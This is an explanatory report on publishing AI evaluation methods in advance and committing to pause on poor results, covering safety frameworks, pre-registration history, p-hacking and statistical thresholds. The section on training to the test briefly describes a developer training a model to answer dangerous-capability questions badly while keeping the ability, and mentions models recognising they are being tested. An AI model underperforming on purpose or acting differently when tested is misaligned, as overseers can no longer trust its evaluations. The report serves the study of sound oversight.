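# Publishing evaluation methods in advance and promising to pause on poor results

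## What a pre-committed evaluation is and where the practice came from

A pre-committed evaluation is a test whose terms an organisation publishes before it knows the result, along with a promise about what it will do if the result is bad. In AI, an *evaluation* is a test of a system under stated conditions and with a stated scoring method. Medical researchers have routinely registered their trials in advance since the mid-2000s, and some psychologists began doing the same with their studies in the 2010s. From 2023, several AI companies went further by promising to hold back a model, or stop building it, if tests show dangerous abilities and the company lacks adequate safeguards.

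### The parts of a commitment

A hypothetical company, Alder, sells pharmacies a chatbot that answers questions about medicine doses. In March, before any testing, Alder publishes a plan. Pharmacists at a university will write 1,000 questions, put them to the chatbot in June and mark the answers. An answer that could lead someone to take a harmful dose counts as a failure. If there are more than five failures, Alder will take the chatbot off sale until a new version passes the same kind of test. Alder will publish the number of failures by the end of July, whatever it is. The university, not Alder, decides whether the chatbot has exceeded the limit. Alder may change the plan only before marking begins, and must give a month's public notice and explain its reasons.

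Now suppose the pharmacists find nine failures. Each part of the plan blocks one way Alder could evade that result. Without a published *method*, it could decide in July that forty of the questions were unfair and drop them. Without a *threshold*, which is the result, fixed in advance, at which a stated consequence is due, Alder could play down the nine failures by pointing out that 99.1% of the answers were safe. The *duty to publish* prevents Alder from hiding a result it dislikes. The *pause*, a temporary stop to some stated activity, gives a bad result a consequence. Here it covers only sales, so Alder's engineers may go on training the chatbot and using it in the office; a pause on training would be a different and heavier promise. The *judge* must be someone other than Alder, which could otherwise reduce nine failures to five by deciding which answers were really dangerous. The *rule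 for changing the promise* is easy to forget, but without it Alder could rewrite the plan in June and still comply with it.

A *poor score* is a result on the wrong side of the threshold. For the chatbot, that means too many failures. In tests for dangerous abilities, it often means a high mark. A model that does very well on questions about making pathogens has scored poorly, because its developer hoped it would lack that ability.

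### What would make the company accountable

Whether any of this makes Alder accountable depends on what "accountable" means. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted to assess whether European Union institutions were accountable, so he needed a definition that some arrangements would fail to meet. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can take on this obligation voluntarily, as with a voluntary audit, so Alder's promise could still qualify even though nobody forced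 Alder to make it.

In the pharmacy case, Alder is the actor, and the university it names as judge is the forum. The duty to publish obliges Alder to explain itself. The rule for changes keeps that duty binding, because an actor that could rewrite its duties at will could give any account it liked. The forum can question the method and use the threshold as its standard for judgment.

The pause is only partly a consequence in Bovens's sense, because in his scheme consequences follow a judgement on the actor's conduct. If Alder's chatbot fails nine times and Alder takes it off sale, the company loses sales because the product is bad, but it has behaved properly. If Alder keeps selling the chatbot, it has broken its promise, and the penalty has to be something other than the pause it refused, such as a fine, cancelled pharmacy contracts or bad press. Bovens would accept any of these, because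 he counts informal consequences, even the discomfort of having to explain oneself on television, and does not require the forum to impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only expose waste still counts if a parliament can act on the findings. But consequences must be possible, because for Bovens that possibility separates accountability from merely supplying information.

He makes a similar distinction about transparency. A company that posts its test plan and results on a website gives a forum the material it needs, but nobody in particular has to read it or ask questions, so under this definition the company could publish everything and still not be answerable to anyone.

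### Drug trials and psychology experiments

The practice of publishing the method before the results comes from medicine, where the original problem was that some trials were never published. In 1986 the Australian cancer researcher Robert Simes compared published trials in advanced ovarian cancer with trials that researchers had entered in a register at the start. Together, the published trials showed that patients lived longer on a combination of drugs than on a single drug. The registered trials, which included unpublished ones, showed no significant difference. Simes argued for an international register of trials.

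A 1997 American law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that opened in 2000, but many investigators ignored it. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that the company had concealed unfavourable trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents. GlaxoSmithKline settled that August and agreed to post summaries of its trials. In September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider a new trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in July 2005. The editors had no legal powers, but researchers badly wanted to publish in their journals. In 2007 Congress made reporting results a legal requirement for many trials.

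A second problem in psychology was what researchers did with data they already had. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed that ordinary freedom over when to stop collecting data and which measures to report could produce a statistically significant finding where no real effect existed. As a demonstration, they used this freedom to get a significant result that listening to a Beatles song had made students younger. *Pre-registration*, which means publishing or time-stamping hypotheses, methods and analysis rules before anyone has seen the data, removes much of that freedom, or at least lets outsiders see when a researcher has used it. From 2013, some journals also began accepting studies based on the plan alone. Later studies have tried to measure how much these practices improved the research.

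Registration covers only half of Alder's promise. A company that registers a trial and finds its drug useless must report the result publicly, but regulators, rather than the rules of the register, determine whether it must do anything about the drug.

### If-then commitments in AI

In AI, the practice began with the promise to act. An *if-then commitment* has the form "if a test shows X, we will do Y, or stop until we have". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Suppose a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would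 be highly unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. The pause is therefore a fallback for when the safeguards are not ready.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gave this idea its first general shape. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and then went by the name ARC Evals, asked developers for five components:

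- limits, meaning the observations that would make further scaling unsafe;
- protections, meaning the safeguards needed up to that point;
- evaluation, meaning the procedures for catching early warnings;
- response, including readiness to pause;
- accountability, which took in outside verification, third-party criticism and an orderly way of changing the policy.

METR's proposal contains most of Alder's plan and adds the protections. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and presented them as a first step that companies could take before regulation. It also suggested an *escape clause*, a provision that lets a company relax its commitment under stated conditions. In some scenarios, a developer might keep scaling if it judged the risks from its rivals' continued scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other means of preventing them. It would then have to tell its employees,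 its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September 2023, crediting ARC Evals with substantial advice. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. One threshold for the next level up was a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks that tested whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) and every three months. If a model reached a threshold before Anthropic had the required security in place, the company would pause training. Anthropic's companion statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, described the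 commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic loosened that commitment in 2026.

Measured against Alder's plan, the 2023 policy had a method, thresholds, a pause and a duty to publish "where possible". Changes needed approval from Anthropic's board after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body within the company's structure. But Anthropic itself judged the results. If it concluded that a test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level of risk, it would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training.

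METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fuller version, written as a template for developers some way behind the leaders. It leaves blanks for the scores that trigger stricter measures. An internal committee and an *external evaluator* (a body outside the company that tests its models or checks whether it kept its commitments) receive the capability reports and make the final determination together. The developer publishes the reports, with sensitive material redacted, within two weeks of internal approval and commercial release. If it cannot confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting the evaluation, it halts frontier development. The committee must approve any policy change at least two weeks before it takes effect.

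Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments. Under the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They could change their approach if they gave public reasons. They could also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity was out of proportion to the public benefit. The text includes little about who would judge the companies, though they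 had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies of this kind. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, OpenAI's early version allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safeguards. Google DeepMind's policy was more flexible. If safeguards were not ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add further protocols such as more precise early-warning tests. The companies use different names for these documents, but this report calls them all *safety frameworks*. A framework sets out the general rules, while the results for a particular model usually appear in its *system card*, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

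By the December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), twelve companies had published a safety framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Six companies include both (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere includes neither. These conditions may commit the companies to little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development.

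### The claim for and the claim against

The main argument for these commitments is that they bind a company before it has a reason to cheat. In March Alder does not know how its chatbot will do, so a strict limit is easy to accept. By July it has customers and nine failures, and everyone in the meeting has a motive to argue that the limit of five was always too strict. A public promise made in March makes that argument awkward, because outsiders can compare the old limit with the new one. Stelling and colleagues make the same point about stating in advance how much risk a company will accept. Supporters add that the promise is useful before anyone runs a test. A developer that has ruled out going ahead without strong security has a reason to start building it now, and METR hoped that such policies would show companies which protections to put first. Conditional promises can also attract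 people who disagree about the danger, since those who expect no alarming result expect to give up very little.

The main objection to these commitments is that they bind a company to rules written by people who know less than they will when the rules apply. In AI, they may be setting thresholds for systems that nobody has built. Anthropic conceded in its first policy that an attempt to define all its future safety levels at once "would almost certainly not stand the test of time", whereas the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist. The tests may also be poor. METR warned that nobody could be sure of building measures that catch early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker inviting research proposals on AI testing, worried that the methods were not mature enough for the role that if-then commitments gave them. A company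 that keeps its word may then stop a harmless product, release a dangerous one, or fall behind a rival that promised nothing. If Alder's customers turn out to ask mostly about mixing medicines, which nobody thought of in March, the chatbot can pass all 1,000 questions about doses and stay on sale in full compliance with the plan while giving lethal advice on combinations.

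## Publishing the test method before the results

Alder's March plan for testing its chatbot leaves out details needed to run the test. It doesn't specify whether the pharmacists get the version on sale in March or the one Alder finished last week, or whether the chatbot can look up doses in a database, as it does in the shop. It also doesn't specify whether declining to answer counts as a safe answer, a failure or no answer at all. Each of these questions has several reasonable answers. In July, with nine failures and a limit of five, Alder will be inclined to favor the ones that lower the count.

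| What the plan left open | What Alder could argue in July | What the plan could have said in March |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | We have replaced that version, so test the new one. | Test the version on sale on 1 June and no other. |
| Prompts | Customers word their questions more clearly than pharmacists do. | Use these instructions and this question format, word for word. |
| Tools | The dose database was slow that day. | Give the chatbot these tools; if one breaks, stop and rerun the whole test. |
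| Number of attempts | A customer who gets an odd answer asks again. | Ask once and count the first answer. |
| Scoring | Three of the wrong doses would harm only a very small patient. | Mark by this guide, which covers borderline cases. |
| Exclusions | Four of the questions were ambiguous. | Remove ambiguous questions before anyone sees an answer. |

None of the July arguments is absurd, and some may be right. But Alder looked for ambiguous questions because it had nine failures to explain, and it would not have looked if the chatbot had passed the test.

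A company testing its model for dangerous abilities hopes for a low score, and it can get one by not trying very hard. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of solving each task on a list, independently on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt per task will see it solve about 20% of the list. A tester who allows ten, and counts a task as solved if any attempt works, will see about 89%, since 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89. If the threshold is 50%, as it was for one list of tasks in Anthropic's first policy, the number of attempts decides the result. Ten is probably the better number if a real attacker could retry many times and would know when an attempt had worked, but it is too many if the attacker would get only one chance. A tester can choose the number before seeing the model's score, by considering what attackers could do.

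### Ten fair tests and one bad product

Suppose a product should fail, but there are ten defensible ways to set up the test, and under each one the product has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tester picks one set-up in advance, the product passes 5% of the time. If the tester runs all ten and reports the best result, the product needs to pass only one. Assuming for now that the chances are independent, it fails all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so it passes about 40% of the time. With twenty set-ups, it would pass about 64% of the time.

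This can happen without anyone running ten tests and hiding nine. A conscientious tester can run one set-up, see the product fail, fix a real flaw in the set-up and try again, stopping at the first pass. If she is willing to try up to ten versions, the bad product has the same 40% chance of passing, even though she can truthfully say that every change was an improvement.

That figure assumes the ten set-ups are independent, but real set-ups share a model and usually most of the questions, so a product that fails under one will tend to fail under the next. If the ten always agreed, running all of them would leave the figure at 5%.

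Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much results can vary with the set-up when language models replace human participants in behavioural experiments. Her example is anchoring, the tendency of people who have just seen a high number to make higher estimates. She tested nine models with three sets of standing instructions, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 set-ups. On her scale, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, report "consistent" human-like anchoring across all of them, and appear unusually careful.

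Some of that spread must come from real differences between the nine models and the five questions, and a company testing a single product has fewer things to vary. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. But the exercise shows that results can vary widely across choices that a reader would not question.

She also explains why the problem is worse here than in psychology. Another round of human participants takes weeks and costs enough to discourage a researcher from trying everything, whereas another run on a model takes seconds and costs pennies. Standard AI benchmarks are just as cheap to rerun, but everyone uses the same questions and scoring rules. Many tests for dangerous abilities are designed for the occasion, so researchers can change them as well as rerun them cheaply. The economist John Horton and two colleagues drew the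 opposite conclusion in 2023. They thought pre-registration had little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, presumably because anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that a rerun shows only whether the reported set-up gives the reported result, not what happened in any other set-ups the researcher tried.

Fixing a single set-up is the simplest solution, but the result then depends on one arbitrary choice. The tester can instead register all ten set-ups and promise to report every result, but then she also needs a rule for combining them. If she requires a pass on every set-up, bad products will almost never pass by luck, but a good product with a 95% chance on each will fail 40% of the time, by the same calculation as before. Or she can accept a single pass but make each test stricter, so that a bad product has a 0.5% chance of passing any one of them. That brings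 the overall risk of passing a bad product back to about 5%, though good products will also be less likely to pass each test. Any of these rules could suit some product, but she has to choose one before she sees the ten results.

### What the plan has to settle

Vaccaro's template for a plan begins with the items in Alder's table and is stricter about them. The tester names the exact version of the model, because one product name can cover several, and the date of access, because providers sometimes change a model without renaming it. She includes the full prompts, since small changes in wording can alter the answers, and states the limits on time, answer length and retries. If another AI model will mark the answers, as often happens, she names it and gives its instructions. She says how she will handle refusals and garbled answers. She also picks the main outcome and the rule for interpreting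 it, and labels everything else as exploration.

Two of Vaccaro's requirements cover work done before the plan is written. She wants the plan to disclose how many prompts and models the tester tried, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Testers have to try things out, and someone who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one may have done nothing wrong, but she may also have chosen it because it gave the answer she expected. If a test has to adapt as it goes, the tester writes the adaptation down as a rule, for example that she will switch to harder questions from a reserve list if the model gets more than 90% of the pilot questions right. She may still depart from the plan if she says so and gives her reasons.

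*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) extracts 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation and arranges them by stage of work. The list includes registration at two stages. Before building the test, its developers publish what they intend to measure, which kinds of task they will use, how they will select or reject tasks, and how much access to the model they will have. After building it and before running it, the testers register their hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules and permitted deviations, along with the score they expect.

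Early registration covers the choice of what to test, which later registration misses. By the time Alder's pharmacists have finished 1,000 questions, someone has already decided that the test covers single doses and not mixing medicines. A plan registered the day before the test would leave that gap in place. Registering earlier at least gives a critic time to point out the gap while the pharmacists are still writing.

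The same list includes an item that Reuel and colleagues call decision linkage, in which the developer states which decisions the results will inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as releasing a product or holding it back. A registered test plan that includes this item becomes a commitment of the kind Alder made. However, Reuel and colleagues present the list as a draft for experts to debate, not as a finished standard.

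Current practice is far from publishing test methods in advance. Reuel and colleagues also gathered more than 100,000 published results and checked whether readers could find the basic settings needed to repeat each test. At least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same combination, the outsiders had given 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. These reports were written after the tests, when stating the settings takes almost no effort. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, observe that AI research venues do not require pre-registration, which would involve stating the settings beforehand. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, which drew few papers compared with the conference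 itself.

### Registering before the model exists

A dishonest researcher can defeat most of these safeguards by trying out set-ups before registering one. They might test forty in private, register the one that works, and then present a repeat of that test as new. Vaccaro's answer is to have researchers disclose their pilot work. She admits that dishonest researchers can lie about it, though a public record and shared raw outputs make lying riskier.

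*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a safeguard against researchers secretly trying out a test before they preregister it. The researcher registers her plan, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which she could not have used to tune the test.

Thomas and colleagues worry about *p-hacking*, the usual name for the kind of search that produced the Beatles result. Many researchers now use language models as measuring instruments, for instance to sort documents, and they can p-hack by rewording the prompt. To find out how often a rewording that gives the desired result on one model fails to do so on another, Thomas and colleagues built two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a human or an AI wrote each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate widely available chatbots,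 so the true share of AI reviews should be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The people keeping the diaries had not been put on a diet, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time.

The team tried 11 set-ups on each task, varying the wording of the instructions, the use of examples, the randomness of the model's answers and whether the model was given one item at a time or ten. A set-up counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

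After testing 14 existing models, the researchers registered the data, set-ups, thresholds and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026, along with the criteria for which future models would qualify. The first to qualify was xAI's Grok 4.20, which came out six days later, and five more followed by the end of May. Across all 20 models, a set-up that had hacked one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). Most of those cases come from models that existed before the registration. In the smaller, strictly pre-registered comparison, six of the seven set-ups that had worked on the last model before the registration failed on Grok 4.20.

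The diary figure is less impressive when compared with the base rate. In that task, 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and set-up (24%) crossed the 53% line. Among set-ups that had just crossed it on one model, 27% crossed it again on the next. A set-up that had crossed the line was therefore only slightly more likely than any other to cross it again, and most of the diary hacks were probably luck. Someone tossing a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach 53 about three times in ten. The review task gives more evidence that some tricks carry over between models. About 12% of all combinations crossed the line in that task, compared with 26% of those that had crossed it on the previous model.

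The protocol is still useful, because a tester who reports the best of ten results is benefiting from luck. But the protection seems to come from committing to one set-up before testing it on something new, and new questions might serve as well as a new model. Thomas and colleagues also emphasize the commitment. Four of the six later models were still hacked by at least one of their 11 set-ups, so a researcher who waited for a better model and then searched for a set-up that worked would often have found one.

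They also tested counter-moves. If the researcher registers either the set-up with the strongest result on the current model or the one with the best record so far, at least 60% of hacks still fail. If she limits herself to one company's models, at least half fail, though the samples are small. In the diary task, real effects held up about as well on a new model as in a repeat on the old one. The median wait is only about ten days. All of these findings come from two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each.

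AI companies could easily adopt the idea of publishing test methods in advance, because their safety frameworks are already plans for models that do not yet exist. However, they would need to let testers improve the set-up for each new model. A set-up perfected on last year's model may not bring out everything this year's can do, perhaps because the new model can use tools the old one could not. On tests where a low score is the good result, keeping the old set-up would then make the new model look safer than it is. The company could register the old set-up as a minimum, let testers add better prompts and tools, and count the highest score. Testers could still try many set-ups, but the extra attempts could only raise the score, which would count against the company. This would also produce more false alarms, because a harmless model tested with ten set-ups has ten chances to look dangerous.

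### Training to the test

The more exactly Alder describes its test in March, the better its engineers can prepare for it by June. If the plan includes the 1,000 questions, they can train the chatbot on the right answers. The chatbot will then pass, but its answer to a question outside the test may still kill someone. This can happen without any bad intent, because published questions spread across the web and developers train models on text from the web, a problem researchers call contamination. In a test for a dangerous ability, a developer could do the reverse and train the model to refuse the published questions or answer them badly, while the ability remained available to anyone who asked differently. Bank supervisors face a similar problem when they consider disclosing the models behind their stress tests.

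If Alder learns that the test is about doses and trains its chatbot on a pharmacology textbook, customers benefit. Preparation becomes harmful when it raises the score without improving the chatbot's ability, and to do that engineers generally need the questions themselves or something close to them. The usual solution is to publish the method and keep the questions secret. Alder can announce how the pharmacists will choose questions, how many will concern each class of drug, how they will mark the answers and what a few sample questions look like, without revealing the questions on the test.

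While the questions are secret, nobody outside Alder can tell whether it swapped the hard ones for easy ones in May. To let outsiders check this later, Alder publishes a *cryptographic hash* of the questions in March. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a sound method, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct a second file that matches it. When Alder releases the questions in August, anyone can repeat the calculation, and if the strings match, these are the questions Alder had in March. If outsiders could guess the contents of the file, they could hash each guess and look for a match, so Alder adds a long random number to the file before hashing and reveals that number in August too.

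The hash shows only that the items did not change. Alder had the questions all spring, so its engineers could have trained the chatbot on them. The questions could also have been easy from the start. Or Alder could have written twenty sets, published their hashes in different obscure places, and revealed only the set on which the chatbot did well. This is the ten-set-up trick again, and the remedy is a public register in which Alder must list every hash and eventually reveal the set behind each one.

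Once Alder reveals the questions in August, they will be on the web and it can't reuse them. Alder could instead hash each question separately and reveal only a random sample, which would save the rest for another year. The public would then have to judge the whole set by the sample.

An outsider can hold the questions instead. If the university writes them and shows them to nobody at Alder, its engineers can't train the model on them, at least before the first test. But the chatbot runs on Alder's computers, and Alder's logs may keep the questions once the pharmacists type them in. The university must therefore run the model on its own machines, get a promise that Alder won't look, or write new questions for every test. New questions cost money and make the results harder to compare, since a better score in December may just mean the questions were easier. The public also has to trust the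 university to write good questions and keep them from Alder, and a university that wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient.

These measures work best together. The university writes the questions, publishes a hash, runs the test once and then releases everything. Even so, outsiders see the questions only after the result, too late to improve them. Reuel and colleagues ask testers to report this trade-off, including what they keep secret and how that hinders anyone who wants to repeat the test. They also ask for checks on whether the model can detect that it is being tested. Keeping the questions secret does not help with this, because a model may recognise a test from its style.

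### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

Medicine has the longest record of publishing test methods in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease from the NHLBI, the American government's institute for heart, lung and blood research. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been entered in the public register before publication.

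Registration may have done this by preventing researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than their declared main outcome. Before registration, some of them might have presented that benefit as the main result. Nearly a quarter of the earlier papers had not said what their main outcome was. Kaplan and Irvin think that if researchers had been free to choose the outcome, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

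They also say they cannot show that registration caused the drop. All the trials after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around then could explain the drop equally well. The later trials compared drugs with placebos about as often as the earlier ones did (64% against 60%), so tougher comparisons do not explain it. But the drop could still reflect improvements in ordinary heart care, which left less for a new treatment to add. It could also reflect the institute's direct involvement in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones.

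The funding dates in the paper's own tables raise a further doubt about the effect of registration. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before the register opened in 2000, so many of them can hardly have been registered before they began, though they were registered before publication. These trials may have had careful private protocols from the start, in which case the protocols explain part of the result. Separating the effect of registration from everything else would require registered and unregistered trials from the same years, ideally assigned at random.

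Psychology journals accept some studies, called *registered reports*, on the basis of their plans alone. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers from the same period. The data supported the first hypothesis tested in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is suspiciously high even without the comparison. Psychologists often aim for a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Even if every hypothesis were true, such studies would come out positive only 80% of the time. Something must be keeping negative results out of the ordinary literature or turning them into positive ones. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduce one or both of these problems. Their comparison can't show which, because the format both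 fixes the analysis in advance and guarantees publication even if the result is disappointing. Researchers also choose when to use the format. If they tend to use it for hypotheses they think are unlikely to be true, or to repeat studies they doubt, that choice explains part of the gap.

Alder would be registering a test of its own product, with money at stake, so the most useful evidence may come from checks on whether researchers kept to their plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared new trials in five leading medical journals with the plans for those trials. All five journals had endorsed a standard for correct reporting. According to a summary in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the team looked at 67 trials published between October 2015 and January 2016. The trials' researchers had left out 354 outcomes they had promised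 to report and added 357 new ones without saying so, about five of each per trial. Goldacre and colleagues judged 58 of the trials misreported and wrote a correction letter to the journal about each one.

The counts combine main and minor outcomes, so they do not show how many trials reached the wrong conclusion. Some omissions may also have been harmless or due to lack of space. But these were prominent trials in journals that had publicly promised to prevent this. Because the trials were registered, anyone, including editors and reviewers, could have found the switches by comparing the plans with the published papers, but it took a team of volunteers and researchers in Oxford to do so.

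## Deciding which score triggers a pause

Applying Alder's limit of five failures in 1,000 answers only requires counting. AI companies often describe the trigger in words instead of a number. Meta, for example, asks in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophes on its list. It measures this by *uplift*, or how much further someone gets with the model than without it.

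### Numbers and descriptions

A pause threshold can be written as a description of the capability people fear, such as "could help a novice build a biological weapon." That description will still apply when this year's tests are out of date, but somebody has to decide when a model fits it. Two honest committees could look at the same model and disagree about whether a biology graduate is a novice, or whether help counts if a patient person could have found it in a library.

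A numerical threshold can settle disputes about whether a model's test result is poor, but not about what the model can do outside the test. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4.1 scores 61% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, against 22% for human experts. This doesn't show whether Grok could help a novice build a weapon, because no novice took part and nobody built anything. xAI also cautioned that such human scores probably understate what experts can do within their own specialities.

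Vague words can also affect whether a company runs a test at all. Google has committed to fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher describes one case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a post for the watchdog group the Midas Project. In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further safety tests. A rule such as "retest after any gain of ten points on this benchmark" would have left Google less to interpret.

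A company can also use both kinds of trigger. Google DeepMind (2025) defines critical capability levels, watches for them with early-warning tests, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because people make the final decision after seeing the test score, the promise binds the company only as much as the rules for that decision do.

Alder's limit of five failures sets a minimum quality, whereas a limit on helping to build weapons caps a dangerous ability. Careless testing makes a model more likely to fail the first kind of limit and more likely to pass the second. If the pharmacists set up Alder's chatbot badly, it gives worse answers and Alder loses sales, so Alder will soon find the mistake. A careless weapons test lets the model pass, and nobody at the company has a commercial reason to investigate.

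The two limits also require different remedies. Alder can improve a chatbot that gives wrong doses. Honest biologists also use a model's knowledge of virology, so a developer may not want to remove it and may instead add safeguards such as refusals, filters and protection against theft.

### Fifteen failures and a limit of 2%

Suppose Alder has a second chatbot, which handles customers' orders, and has promised not to sell it if it fails in more than 2% of conversations. In a test of 1,000 conversations it fails in 15, or 1.5%, which is under the limit. But another 1,000 conversations might have produced 11 failures or 22. The rate that matters to customers is the true rate, the share of conversations that would fail over a very long run.

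A 95% *Wilson interval* gives the range of true rates that fit the count. It contains every rate p for which the measured 1.5% lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/1,000). Such intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of tests. Here it runs from about 0.9% to 2.5%, so the chatbot could be well inside the limit or clearly outside it.

Alder's plan could use the measured rate, in which case the chatbot goes on sale if it has 20 failures or fewer. Or it could require the top of the interval to be no higher than 2%. At a true rate of 2% the standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, so the measured rate must be at least 0.87 points below 2%, which allows at most 11 failures. With 15 failures, the chatbot would go on sale under the first rule but not the second.

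The table shows how often each rule would keep a product off sale, depending on the product's true failure rate and the size of the test.

| True failure rate | 1,000 conversations, measured rate | 1,000 conversations, top of interval | 10,000 conversations, measured rate | 10,000 conversations, top of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 30% | almost never | almost never |
| 1.5% | 8% | 82% | almost never | 3% |
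| 2.5% | 82% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | almost always |

With 1,000 conversations, the rule based on the measured rate passes a product with a true failure rate of 2.5% about 18% of the time. The rule based on the top of the interval almost never passes such a product, but it stops a good product with a true rate of 1% about 30% of the time. Alder can reasonably choose the first rule if a failure means a late parcel, but the second looks better if a failure means a poisoned customer.

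A larger test makes this choice easier. With ten times as many conversations, the interval is about a third as wide. If 150 out of 10,000 went wrong, it would run from about 1.3% to 1.8%, and the chatbot would go on sale under either rule. For products very close to the limit, though, the result still depends largely on chance. A product with a true rate of exactly 2% passes the rule on the measured rate about half the time, even with 10,000 conversations.

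The rules also give Alder different incentives about test size. Under the rule on the measured rate, a company with a bad product is more likely to pass with a small test. With only 100 conversations and two failures allowed, a product with a true failure rate of 2.5% passes 54% of the time. Under the stricter rule, 100 conversations can't be enough, because the interval reaches 3.7% even with no failures. Alder would need at least 189 conversations to be able to pass. The stricter rule counts the uncertainty of a small test against the company, which is a good argument for using it even where failures are fairly harmless.

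Another rule, which favours the company, is to stop sales only if the whole interval lies above the limit. Alder's first chatbot had nine failures in 1,000, which gives an interval from about 0.47% to 1.7%. Its limit of five failures in 1,000 is 0.5%, so Alder could truthfully say that the result was compatible with a true rate within the limit. The plan prevents Alder from using this argument because the limit is a count of failures in the test. If the plan had promised only "a failure rate of no more than 0.5%", Alder could have used the argument to resist a pause.

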